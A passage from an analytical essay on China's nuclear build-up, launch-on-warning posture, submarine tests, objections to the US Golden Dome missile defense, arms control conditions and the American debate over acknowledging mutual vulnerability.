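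The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had in the low 600s at the end of 2024, so it would need to add roughly 65 to 80 a year. It added about 100 a year between 2022 and 2024 by the Pentagon's count, but the Pentagon also reports that production then slowed, so its projection assumes that production will speed up again. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. The same method produced the earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the Pentagon has left out of its last three annual reports.

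Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the official figures are much too low. Schneider reasonably asks why China would make fewer warheads while adding launchers and expanding its warhead factories, and suspects Chinese disinformation. A simpler explanation is that China has already made warheads for missiles it has not yet fielded, as Kristensen and colleagues believe, and so could slow production without leaving new missiles unarmed.

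Schneider also cites a projection by the analyst Richard Fisher of 6,328 to 8,260 Chinese warheads by 2035. Even the lower figure would require more than 600 new warheads a year, about six times the fastest recent pace. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium would support about 1,000 warheads, and a much larger arsenal would require producing more. Zhang considers nuclear material a weaker limit than many analysts assume, but still rules out parity with the United States. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. To match the 3,700 usable American warheads by then, China would have to add more than 600 a year.

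### Early warning and launch on warning

China appears to be preparing a launch-on-warning posture, which its military calls an "early warning counterstrike". According to the Pentagon, China's early warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. China had probably put five such satellites in orbit by early 2025. In December 2024 the Rocket Force fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, as a launch on warning from silos would require. China's new silos also suit launch on warning because they hold solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly.

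An exercise in November 2021 came closer still. Umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to fire their missiles before the enemy missile arrived. Kristensen and colleagues note that the published account did not identify the unit as nuclear or conventional.

The main reason to doubt that China can launch on warning at any moment is that Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. An incoming intercontinental missile would arrive in about half an hour, which leaves little time to fetch a warhead from storage and fit it. In April 2026 China told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces keep a "moderate" alert level and would raise it under a nuclear threat. China might therefore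 be able to launch on warning only after a crisis had begun. Xi has also purged the Rocket Force's leadership since 2023, and may be reluctant to give its officers custody of warheads.

Launch on warning would not fit minimum deterrence, in which delayed retaliation is enough. It could fit assured retaliation, although China would be protecting its missiles by firing them before an attack landed rather than by making them able to survive one. Even without launch on warning, the silos might protect the force by using up American warheads. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos would take 640, more than a third of the 1,770 the United States has deployed. American planners could not safely ignore the empty silos unless they knew which ones were empty.

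### Submarines and the July 2026 test

Submarines are the traditional way to make retaliation certain, because an attacker has trouble finding them. China has six that carry nuclear missiles, but by one estimate the original design is about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian submarines. In a war, China would probably keep its submarines in protected waters near its coast. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometers, so it could reach the northwestern United States from China's northern waters, but no part of the continental United States from the South China Sea.

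The Pentagon has described China's submarine patrols as near-continuous since 2021. But on March 8, 2026, satellite images showed four of the six submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day. It is also unclear whether the submarines carry nuclear warheads at sea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimated that they did. A year later, the same researchers wrote that some American officials had told them the submarines carried warheads, but that they had no confirmation of this.

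On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. A navy spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), called the launch routine annual training, said China had notified the relevant countries, and denied that it was aimed at anyone. *China test launches strategic SLBM* (Hill, 2026) reports that several countries in the region condemned the launch. Perry World House counts it as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024.

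Analysts disagree about which missile China tested. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, flying its full range of about 7,200 kilometers for the first time. Guo and Liang (2026), in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, quote a Chinese military expert who put the range above 8,000 kilometers and identified it as a missile from the September 2025 parade in Beijing, which suggests the JL-3. A successful JL-3 test would be stronger evidence that China can retaliate against the United States, since the JL-2 cannot reach the US mainland from waters near China. But a test of either missile would not help much in determining whether China's posture is assured retaliation or limited deterrence, because both postures require working submarine missiles.

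### Which label fits now

The term "minimum deterrence" described China's forces well until the last decade, but it no longer does. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, called the build-up a "significant recalibration" of the old strategy. But if a minimum can rise by 350 silos, outsiders can no longer use the label to predict China's forces.

Limited deterrence fits part of China's regional missile force. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead about 4,000 kilometers, far enough to reach American bases on Guam and in Northeast Asia. The Pentagon judges it accurate enough for low-yield nuclear weapons, and thinks China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons. The Pentagon says these would give the Chinese military an option it has long wanted, limited nuclear counterstrikes on military targets. This is the best current evidence for Johnston's reading. But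 a counterstrike follows an enemy's nuclear attack, so these weapons need not imply first use. Regional missiles account for only about 100 of China's 620 warheads, and most DF-26s probably have conventional missions.

Assured retaliation best fits China's arsenal as a whole. About two-thirds of the warheads are for intercontinental missiles, and the silos, mobile launchers and early-warning satellites all make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation. Zhang argues that China is applying its old standard, a reliable capacity to strike back, to a stronger adversary. If, as Wu argues, China previously had only the attacker's uncertainty to rely on, it may now be acquiring assured retaliation against the United States for the first time.

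The label has also lasted because it is hard to refute. In the earlier hypothetical attack, five of China's 200 missiles got through. If the attacker destroyed 19 in 20 on the ground instead of nine in ten, China would need 400 missiles to get the same five through. An analyst can explain almost any increase this way by assuming Beijing expects American weapons to improve.

### Signs of a change of aim

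Some analysts think China now wants more than the ability to retaliate. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tong Zhao questioned whether Beijing's goal was still limited to nuclear stability with the United States. He pointed to China's growing interest in launching under attack and its stated ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". The Pentagon believes China probably wants its nuclear forces to discourage other countries from joining a conventional war, for example over Taiwan.

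Such a change might not be visible in the weapons themselves. An arsenal built purely for retaliation could still make China bolder in a conventional war if its leaders expected fear of escalation to hold the United States back. Chinese experts' statements to foreigners are not decisive either, because many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy themselves, according to Semafor's summary of a 2026 essay by Zhao.

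Analysts could learn more about China's posture from when it stops building than from the growth itself. In the 1980s, China stopped expanding its force and producing nuclear material for weapons once it could strike back at Soviet cities. A force built for assured retaliation should level off again when enough of it can survive an American attack. Zhang expects its final size to depend heavily on American missile defenses and on the weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch. Growth alongside an expanding American defense would therefore be weak evidence that China has a different posture. If the American programs stalled and China kept building at the same pace, assured retaliation would become a much weaker explanation.

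Limited deterrence would become a more plausible description of China's posture if most new warheads went to regional missiles, especially in low-yield versions, and if the Rocket Force practiced using nuclear weapons first against military bases. The nuclear exercises that China has publicized have instead concentrated on surviving an attack and retaliating. Keeping warheads on the silo missiles in peacetime would be a major change in readiness, but it would not by itself show a change of aim, because a government that sought only to retaliate might do the same if it feared losing its missiles. A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons unless American forces stayed out of a war over Taiwan would be much stronger evidence, since a posture aimed only at retaliation rules out such threats.

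## The Chinese case that American concepts protect American advantage

Chinese arms control specialists mostly accept the narrow definition of strategic stability but object to how Washington applies it. The United States has about six usable warheads for every Chinese one. A freeze on both arsenals would preserve that lead, and openness about numbers and locations would expose the smaller force more than the larger one. The US military is also developing the means to destroy or intercept the weapons China would retaliate with, which is destabilizing by the narrow definition. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control* (2026), written from a Chinese perspective, complains that Washington criticizes China for avoiding arms control talks but "never took Chinese concerns seriously".

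### Who gains from limits and openness

In his essay for Brookings, Li Bin argues that growth in China's arsenal generally helps stability because it secures each side's ability to retaliate. He thinks some American experts worry about the growth because they are used to nuclear superiority, and do not consider its effect on stability. Li has a good case on crisis stability, since Washington has less reason to strike first at a force that would survive. But he does not address arms-race stability, which weakens if the United States builds more weapons in response.

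Whether a numerical limit preserves the American advantage depends on its form. A freeze today would leave the United States with 3,700 usable warheads and China with 620. Halving both arsenals would keep the ratio the same, at 1,850 to 310, but leave China with fewer weapons to spare if it were attacked. A common ceiling of 1,500 would require the United States to give up more than half its usable warheads while allowing China to more than double its own. The Chinese argument therefore applies to freezes and equal percentage cuts, but not to every limit.

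Transparency is harder for China to accept than for the United States. China once relied on secrecy about the number of its weapons to protect a force that an attacker might otherwise have destroyed. Chinese planners would gain little from a list of American missile bases because they could not destroy them all, but American planners might use a list of Chinese bases to choose targets. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security environment.

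This reasoning does not justify all of China's secrecy. After China's submarine missile test in July 2026, the US State Department complained that China's notice was late, lacked detail and fell well short of the standards of the other four recognized nuclear powers. Global Times' *US' criticism on China's missile test typical example of double standards* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had notified Washington in advance and that the Americans launch missiles from submarines every year. But fuller notice of a test would hardly help an attacker find Chinese missiles in a war. Beijing also said nothing for five years about its desert silos, and first acknowledged what they held in September 2026, according to Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). Western satellites could already see the silos,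 so silence could not hide them, though it may have helped hide which ones were loaded.

### How damage limitation would work against China

Chinese analysts usually judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. According to Zhao, they think American strategy does both and cite Washington's emphasis on damage limitation as evidence. American scholars' debates about "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm an enemy's nuclear forces, have added to their suspicion. Washington denies that it seeks to fight and win nuclear wars, and it has other reasons for wanting to limit damage.

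An attack of this kind would begin with finding the mobile missiles. Suppose a missile truck can travel at 40 kilometers an hour. If the last sighting came an hour before impact, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometers. If it came five minutes before, the circle shrinks to about 35 square kilometers, which a few nuclear warheads could cover. More frequent satellite passes and faster image analysis would shorten the interval.

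*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. The studies are good evidence of these fears, but weaker evidence of what American systems can do.

Submarines present a similar problem. If an American vessel is already following a Chinese missile submarine when a war begins, it may be able to sink the submarine before it launches its missiles. Accurate conventional weapons could destroy some of China's nuclear weapons on land. *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Zhao 2020) reports that Chinese experts worry that such weapons, combined with nuclear ones, would make an American first strike more likely to succeed.

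Li points out that a small number of interceptors could then shoot down the few missiles that survived. This helps explain why China sees missile defense as a greater potential threat to its deterrent than other American capabilities, a view that Zhao and Stefanovich (2023) documented in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*.

### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses assumed figures, not estimates of real performance. Each Chinese missile carries one warhead. An American first strike destroys 90 percent of the missiles, and 80 percent of the survivors work. The United States has 44 interceptors, roughly the number in its existing ground-based system, and fires four at each incoming warhead, so it can engage 11 warheads. It stops 90 percent of those it engages.

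| | 20 missiles | 400 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the first strike | 2 | 40 |
| Work, so their warheads arrive | 1.6 | 32 |
| Warheads engaged | 1.6 | 11 |
| Warheads stopped | 1.44 | 9.9 |
| Warheads that get through | 0.16 | about 22 |

The figures include fractions of a warhead because they are averages. China had about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States until the mid-2000s, according to Zhao's 2020 study. The larger figure is close to the Pentagon's count of China's intercontinental missiles, which Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, gives as around 400. But Ellis also cites a US congressional commission's suggestion that only about 100 of China's missiles can strike the continental United States, so the second column may overstate China's present force.

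With 20 times as many missiles, China gets nearly 140 times as many warheads through, because the defender runs out of interceptors. This gives China a strong incentive to build more missiles. If each missile succeeds or fails independently, the defense reduces the small force's chance of landing at least one warhead in retaliation from about 81 percent to about 15 percent.

Against the large force, better tracking would help the United States more than extra interceptors. With twice as many interceptors, 88, about 12 warheads would still get through. If better tracking let the first strike destroy 97 percent of the missiles instead of 90, only about one warhead would get through, even with the original 44 interceptors. China therefore has reason to worry about American sensors and interceptors together, even if neither would be decisive alone.

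The model omits several factors that would help China. Chinese missiles could carry decoys or several warheads each, and China could attack the radars that guide the interceptors or launch its missiles on warning. The model also omits a factor that would hurt China. A single attack on China's command system might keep many surviving missiles from launching, so their fates would not be independent. The model assumes that the United States could destroy the same share of 400 missiles as of 20, although at two warheads per missile it would need 800 warheads instead of 40. It also does not specify how many warheads must get through to deter an American president.

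### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

Chinese objections to American missile defense began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s program to stop Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. Li recalls that Chinese experts worried particularly that space would become a battlefield, and he traces China's diplomacy against weapons in space to that concern. China's relations with Washington were fairly good at the time, and the US military had removed China from its nuclear war plans in 1982. It put China back in 1992, according to Zhao's 2020 study.

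In the late 1990s the United States turned to interceptors based on land and at sea. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between Washington and Moscow still limited such defenses to keep each country vulnerable to the other's retaliation. China was not a party but benefited, because a limit meant to keep the United States vulnerable to thousands of Soviet warheads also kept it vulnerable to 20 Chinese ones. President George W. Bush's administration withdrew from the treaty in 2002, which Zhao says severely worsened Chinese fears.

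Washington said its homeland missile defenses were for "rogue states", chiefly North Korea and Iran, not for China. Li complains that it never gave a more substantial explanation. The assurance did not satisfy Beijing, because a defense built to stop a few North Korean missiles might also stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. Beijing suspected Washington of a long-term plan to acquire the ability to intercept everything China could fire in retaliation. The dispute spread to regional defenses in 2016, when the United States deployed THAAD, a system against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. President Xi said THAAD severely harmed China's strategic security interests.

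Some Chinese military researchers made the argument in American terms. In *美国导弹防御助推段拦截技术及其战略影响*, a study from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, Luo Xi (2019) examined American work on boost-phase interception, or hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. Luo argued that it would weaken an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons and damage both crisis stability and arms-race stability. Those two make up the narrow American definition of strategic stability, so Luo was disputing American policy rather than the definition.

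Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a much larger program. It would combine defenses on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and Trump aims to complete it by the end of 2029. When he announced $25 billion in initial funding in May 2025, Mao Ning said that the United States was "obsessed with seeking its own absolute security", according to RTHK's *China slams Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile plan* (2025). Chinese officials use "absolute security" to mean security pursued without regard for the security of others.

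Guo Xiaobing directs arms control studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research center under China's Ministry of State Security. He noted that with Golden Dome, the United States had for the first time openly aimed its strategic missile defenses at peer or near-peer competitors. Li relays this point in his Brookings essay and concludes that, from a Chinese perspective, Washington has publicly abandoned strategic stability. Washington had never clearly committed to strategic stability with Beijing, since it had never accepted mutual vulnerability with China. But Golden Dome did end the assurance that American homeland defenses were not directed at China.

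According to *Golden Dome for America*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Guo also objected to plans for destroying missiles before launch, which American planners call "left of launch". Air University (2025), the US Air Force's center for military education, also found that Chinese government and military sources were particularly concerned about what they call "active launch suppression". A program that includes such attacks is not purely defensive, and its strikes could be the first stage of the damage-limiting attack that Chinese planners fear.

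In a newspaper column, *美国“金穹”系统加剧太空冲突风险* (2025), Guo focused on space, which he calculated would receive about $20 billion of the system's first $25 billion. Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles in their boost phase, when they are slow and most vulnerable. But these interceptions would often take place over the opponent's territory, which Guo thinks would carry a great risk of escalation. In September 2026, after Washington confirmed that it had deployed weapons in space, Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry urged it to stop its build-up and preparations for war there.

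Golden Dome came too late to explain the start of China's build-up. Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of its new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, about a decade before Golden Dome. The ABM Treaty withdrawal and the earlier interceptors preceded that decision and could have influenced it. CSIS expects Beijing to treat Golden Dome as proof that it was right to build up.

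### China's conditions for negotiating

China's main condition for joining nuclear disarmament talks is that the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, make deep cuts first. The 2025 white paper calls for "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It then calls for all nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

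The white paper does not specify how deep the larger powers' cuts must be. To match China's present 620 warheads, the United States would have to give up about 83 percent of its usable stockpile, but Beijing has never named that or any other figure. China can therefore decide when conditions are ripe, and the gap it complains of may narrow through its own growth as well as through American cuts. China also wants the larger powers' cuts to be verifiable, although its own draft treaty on no first use includes no inspections.

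China makes other demands, though the white paper does not explicitly present them as conditions for talks. It asks nuclear powers to give up deterrence based on first use and to withdraw nuclear weapons deployed abroad. It also urges the United States, which it calls "a certain country", to stop developing and deploying global missile defenses and stop placing offensive missiles near China. It says that no measure to reduce nuclear risks can suit every country, and that creating crises while urging others to reduce the risks is hypocritical.

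The main condition has become harder to meet. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that the expiry of New START in February 2026 left the largest arsenals without limits for the first time in half a century. Zhang wants the three leaders to agree on principles first and then have experts begin negotiations. Talks could then start before any cuts, but Beijing would have to relax its insistence that cuts come first.

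### Whether the defenses could stop a large attack

The most common American reply is that the defenses China objects to could not stop a large attack. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors could cost up to $542 billion. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* reports that the office based its estimates on plans for a defense against "one or two" North Korean missiles.

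Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are away from any given launch site. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that 1,900 would be needed to keep an average of two over every point on Earth. At that ratio, keeping an average of 40 over China's missile fields would require about 38,000. Guo quotes Fred Kennedy, a former head of the US Space Development Agency, as saying that 273 interceptors could stop 96 percent of an attack by 50 missiles. At the institute's ratio, 273 would provide an average of less than a third of an interceptor over any given point, so the two estimates must rest on very different assumptions.

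Many Chinese analysts are also skeptical of Golden Dome. CSIS describes Chinese articles predicting delays, cost overruns and trouble connecting its parts, and some analysts doubt that the program will outlast Trump. Guo argues that a defense could be dangerous even if it worked poorly, because an American government that believed in it might take greater risks. That danger depends on what American leaders would believe in a crisis, so engineering estimates alone cannot rule it out.

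The American reply also assumes that China would fire all its remaining missiles. Zhao's 2020 study compares four cases and finds that defenses would matter least if the United States had used only a few nuclear weapons and China retaliated with its whole force. Defenses would matter a great deal if China wanted to retaliate with only a few missiles. In the example above, the 44 interceptors could engage all of a five-missile retaliation. China might then have to choose between an attack that failed and a much larger one that invited a larger American response.

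The Chinese objection was strongest when China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and the build-up has weakened it. Zhao noticed that Chinese experts seemed no more confident in 2020 than in the mid-1980s, although the US warhead stockpile had fallen from almost 100 times the size of China's to about 12 times. Some of them answered that the United States could once have destroyed China's forces a hundred times over and could still do so ten times over. American missiles have also become more accurate. But Zhao suspects that China's standards have risen because it has more money, sees itself as a great power and wants more options for retaliation. If he is right, limits on American defenses would ease Chinese concerns but might not end the build-up.

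A different American reply, CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, accepts that Golden Dome is meant partly for China. It calls the system a reasonable response to growing threats and sees no sign that China or Russia seeks balance. This is more candid than the old assurance that missile defense was aimed at rogue states, but it also confirms Chinese critics' long-held suspicion that it was aimed at China too.

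### China's own missile defenses

China also develops missile defenses, which makes it harder for Beijing to object in principle to American ones. The white paper says China's are purely for self-defense and do not target any country. Washington has said almost the same about its own system, and Beijing has not accepted that assurance. Asia Times reported in 2025 that China had unveiled plans for a nationwide missile defense network, with an early-warning system combining data from different sensors. But the plan first appeared in an academic paper, which is weaker evidence than a government decision or a budget.

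China can defend the distinction by pointing to the difference in arsenals. If it had the 44 interceptors of the example, it could engage 11 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. It could not destroy most of the rest in a first strike, so American retaliation would remain overwhelming. A modest defense threatens an opponent's retaliation mainly when its owner can also carry out a very effective first strike. This is a good reason to judge the two countries' defenses differently today, but it would become less convincing if China's arsenal and defenses both kept growing.

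China's position on space has a similar weakness. CSIS notes that China has tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon partway around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. China may want the system to get around American defenses, but CSIS also notes that using it could violate the Outer Space Treaty.

In *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*, Zhao suggests that China's work on missile defense could make it easier for the two countries to discuss the subject, since both now have systems to explain. They would need a way to tell a tolerable defense from a threatening one. Zhao's 2020 study found that Washington had not explained how China should distinguish defenses against North Korea from those able to stop Chinese missiles. It also found little serious discussion within China of how much capability would be enough to counter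 American defenses.

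## The American case against acknowledging mutual vulnerability

Chinese officials and scholars have long asked Washington to state publicly that the United States is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation and will remain so. No American president has done this. American specialists disagree about whether Washington should acknowledge this vulnerability and whether it should try to reduce it, though few deny that China could retaliate. *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (Santoro 2022), produced for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, contains essays by American, allied and Chinese authors on both sides of the question.

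In 2012 an advisory board to the State Department wrote that mutual vulnerability with China should be considered "a fact of life". Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who wrote the chapter in Santoro in favor of acceptance, distinguishes acknowledging that fact from accepting it. A government acknowledges vulnerability when it admits that its rival can retaliate. To accept it, the government must also want the rival to feel confident of this, and forgo weapons that would undermine that confidence. President Reagan acknowledged vulnerability without accepting it. In Geneva in 1985 he told Gorbachev that their countries were locked into mutual assured destruction, then called this "uncivilized" and looked to missile defense for a way out.

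In unofficial talks, American participants generally told their Chinese counterparts that Washington tacitly accepted vulnerability but would not make a binding political commitment. According to Roberts, they explained that a commitment would trouble American allies and that Washington wanted its acceptance to depend on how China behaved.

### The stability–instability paradox

According to the stability–instability paradox, two countries that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may be more willing to risk a conventional one. If Chinese leaders considering an invasion of Taiwan think the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, they have a reason to hold back even if they expect to win the conventional war. But if China can retaliate against American cities, they may decide that no president would take that risk for Taiwan. They would then compare only the conventional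 forces, which may favor China near its coast. They might even expect the fear of escalation to keep the United States out of the war.

This reasoning assumes that Chinese leaders would be confident that a conventional war would stay conventional. Lewis Dunn, another contributor to Santoro's volume, thinks such a war would be most likely to turn nuclear through accident or miscalculation, which mutual vulnerability does not prevent. The paradox is a risk rather than a prediction, because that danger might deter China too.

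Roberts relates an argument by Sugio Takahashi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, who sees a precedent in the Cold War. In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States accepted vulnerability to Soviet missiles. Over the next decade, the Soviet Union expanded its nuclear forces, invaded Afghanistan and put new nuclear pressure on Western Europe. Takahashi thinks the crisis ended well largely because Gorbachev happened to come to power. But the order of events does not show that the treaty emboldened Moscow, which could have destroyed American cities even without it.

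Roberts makes a similar point about China. He expects the problem to arise whether or not Washington accepts vulnerability, because China's forces and ambitions are growing. On this view, a declaration would add to the danger only if it changed what Chinese leaders believed about American resolve. Kori Schake, an American defense analyst, told Congress in 2012 that a declaration would lead Beijing to conclude that the United States would sacrifice any interests that conflicted with China's. Some evidence supports her view. Roberts recalls that the Obama administration meant its reassurances to China as signs of restraint, but Beijing interpreted them as retreat.

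### Defending against a limited attack

Some American specialists want to reduce US vulnerability rather than accept it. In October 2022 George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment urged Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability as a fact and a necessary policy. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, Payne (2022) replied in *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability* that vulnerability comes in degrees. He argued that the United States may be unable to stop a large attack but could defend itself against a small one.

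Payne believes China plans to threaten a limited nuclear strike if the United States intervenes in a regional war, expecting Washington to back down for fear of losing American cities. A defense able to stop a few missiles would make that threat less convincing. China could build more missiles to overwhelm the defense, but would then have to threaten a large attack, which American retaliation already deters.

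The argument depends on a clear line between limited and large attacks. If a defense can engage 11 warheads, China could threaten to fire 20, which is far short of all-out war. The same defense would also stop a small Chinese retaliation after an American first strike, the outcome Chinese planners fear. Payne also treats Chinese first-use threats as an established strategy, although China's declared policy and its publicized nuclear exercises concern retaliation.

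### Japanese and South Korean fears

The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. To keep this promise against China, a president might have to put American cities at risk. In his chapter against acknowledgment in the Santoro volume, Matthew Costlow argues that allies may care less about American vulnerability itself than about Washington's acceptance of it. They might take a declaration of mutual vulnerability as a sign that China could frighten the United States into staying out of a war.

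Washington faced a similar problem in 1972, when President Richard Nixon was negotiating a statement of principles with Moscow. He removed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons because of how European allies might interpret it. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the allies feared a lower risk of nuclear war would make conventional aggression more likely.

Japanese experts have raised the same objection about China for years, but Roberts reports that some now recognize that China's ability to retaliate cannot be reversed and want to work out with Washington how to deter China anyway. Santoro also asked Japanese, South Korean and Australian authors to set out the conditions under which their countries could accept acknowledgment, so allied opposition is not absolute. South Korea also has to consider North Korea, which Costlow thinks might refuse to talk if it saw Beijing win a concession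 that way.

CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* points out that the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy contains no explicit commitment to extended deterrence, which gives allies another reason to worry. Washington has therefore weakened its written assurances to them without acknowledging vulnerability to China.

### Whether China would give anything in return

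Costlow's other main objection is that nobody has defined what Washington would be acknowledging. Mutual vulnerability could mean that one Chinese warhead would get through, or enough to destroy the 100 largest American cities. The United States would prefer the lower standard, because any further Chinese weapons would then look excessive, while China would prefer the higher one. If the standard had to hold even after an American first strike, Beijing could object to American offensive missiles as well as to missile defenses.

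Because China has the smaller arsenal, Costlow expects that only Beijing could plausibly accuse the other side of threatening mutual vulnerability. He calls the declaration a "Trojan horse" because it would appear to bind both countries equally, but China could use it to argue against American weapons without offering any limits of its own.

He also doubts that a declaration would slow China's build-up. Washington has never acknowledged vulnerability to China, yet the Chinese arsenal grew slowly for decades before its recent expansion, so the lack of a declaration cannot explain the build-up by itself. A declaration could still have an effect now, because better American weapons and worse relations may have made Beijing more anxious for one.

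Costlow's best evidence is that Beijing did not believe American officials, who said for two decades that homeland missile defense was not aimed at China. Since he wrote, Golden Dome has shown that such assurances do not always last. That makes China's distrust look more reasonable, but it also supports his doubt that another statement would persuade Beijing. Even Roberts warns that a simple presidential declaration might not last beyond the term of the president who made it.

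The November 2023 meeting took place without an American acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability, although Costlow and others had believed that Beijing would not begin official talks without one. An acknowledgment would not have settled the dispute over Taiwan that ended those talks.

### The case for acceptance

Roberts thinks the United States cannot escape vulnerability. Even if American defenses could intercept every ballistic missile, China could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. He also thinks Chinese confidence would make Americans safer by reducing China's incentive to fire early in a crisis. And he wants Washington to decide what nuclear relationship it is seeking, because until then it cannot plan its forces or explain itself to allies.

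His version of acceptance would still allow competition. The United States would keep an arsenal "second to none" and strengthen its ability to protect allies. But it would not combine long-range conventional weapons and homeland defenses on a scale that could deprive China of the ability to retaliate. This limit would provide a criterion for judging weapons, which a bare statement of vulnerability would not.

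Zhao has argued that American acceptance of mutual vulnerability would help defuse the arms race and make Beijing more cooperative, but Roberts doubts it. He thinks a clear statement might have reassured China when the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty, but that Chinese leaders now put little trust in American promises and have invested heavily in their own response. His case therefore rests mainly on benefits to the United States and its allies rather than on Chinese restraint.

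Dunn would make acknowledgment part of a bargain. Washington could offer it in an early package after official talks had begun. In return, China might say where its build-up would end, or promise not to exceed American and Russian force levels. If Beijing refused, Washington would at least learn something about its intentions. But Dunn expects China to want more than an acknowledgment for that much openness. He suggests, for example, that Washington could limit its missile defenses in exchange for limits on China's fast, maneuverable hypersonic weapons. Missile defenses are among the weapons that opponents of acknowledgment most want to keep.

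The Cold War record gives limited support to either side. Heather Williams finds in Santoro that Washington and Moscow never explicitly acknowledged mutual vulnerability. In 1985 they promised not to seek military superiority, but both kept looking for advantages. She prefers broad talks to a statement that might mean little. Dunn replies that the 1972 treaties limited missile defenses and offensive forces, so neither country could escape vulnerability, whatever its military planners wanted. If he is right, the treaty limits mattered more than whether the two countries acknowledged their vulnerability in words.

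### Official wording from 2010 to 2026

American administrations have repeatedly promised stability and dialogue but have traditionally rejected Chinese requests to recognize mutual vulnerability (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). The main texts up to 2022 are listed below.

| Text | Position | What it commits Washington to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 Nuclear Posture Review | Proposes a dialogue with China on strategic stability | Seeking talks | Schoff and Li |
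| 2012 advisory board report | Vulnerability is "a fact of life" | Nothing, since it is only advice | Santoro |
| 2017 National Security Strategy | Missile defense is "not intended to undermine strategic stability" with Russia or China | A statement of intent, with no limit on interceptors | Santoro |
| 2018 Nuclear Posture Review | Seeks stable relations and dialogue with both countries | Seeking talks, while keeping the option of nuclear first use | Santoro; Liang |
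| 2021 interim security guidance | Promises "meaningful dialogue" on new military technologies that affect stability | Seeking talks | Santoro |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The United States might use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances | No promise of restraint on first use | Liang |

The second Trump administration released a National Security Strategy in December 2025 and a National Defense Strategy in January 2026. Disagreements over China reportedly delayed both, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. In the security strategy, the administration promised to stop any country from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. In the defense strategy, it promised to deter aggression by making sure aggression would fail. Both commitments concern regional power, and neither requires Washington to accept vulnerability to Chinese retaliation.

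Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, went further in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby 2026), a speech he gave four days after the Beijing summit. He argued that even a defeated nuclear power could devastate the winner, so the United States must prepare for limited war. He said "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of violence, was not realistically attainable against such an opponent. He also conceded that an opponent fighting near its own territory might care more about the outcome. He did not name China, but these are the conditions that make the stability–instability paradox a problem over Taiwan. He proposed stopping an invader from seizing and holding territory, forcing it to choose between accepting failure and escalating.

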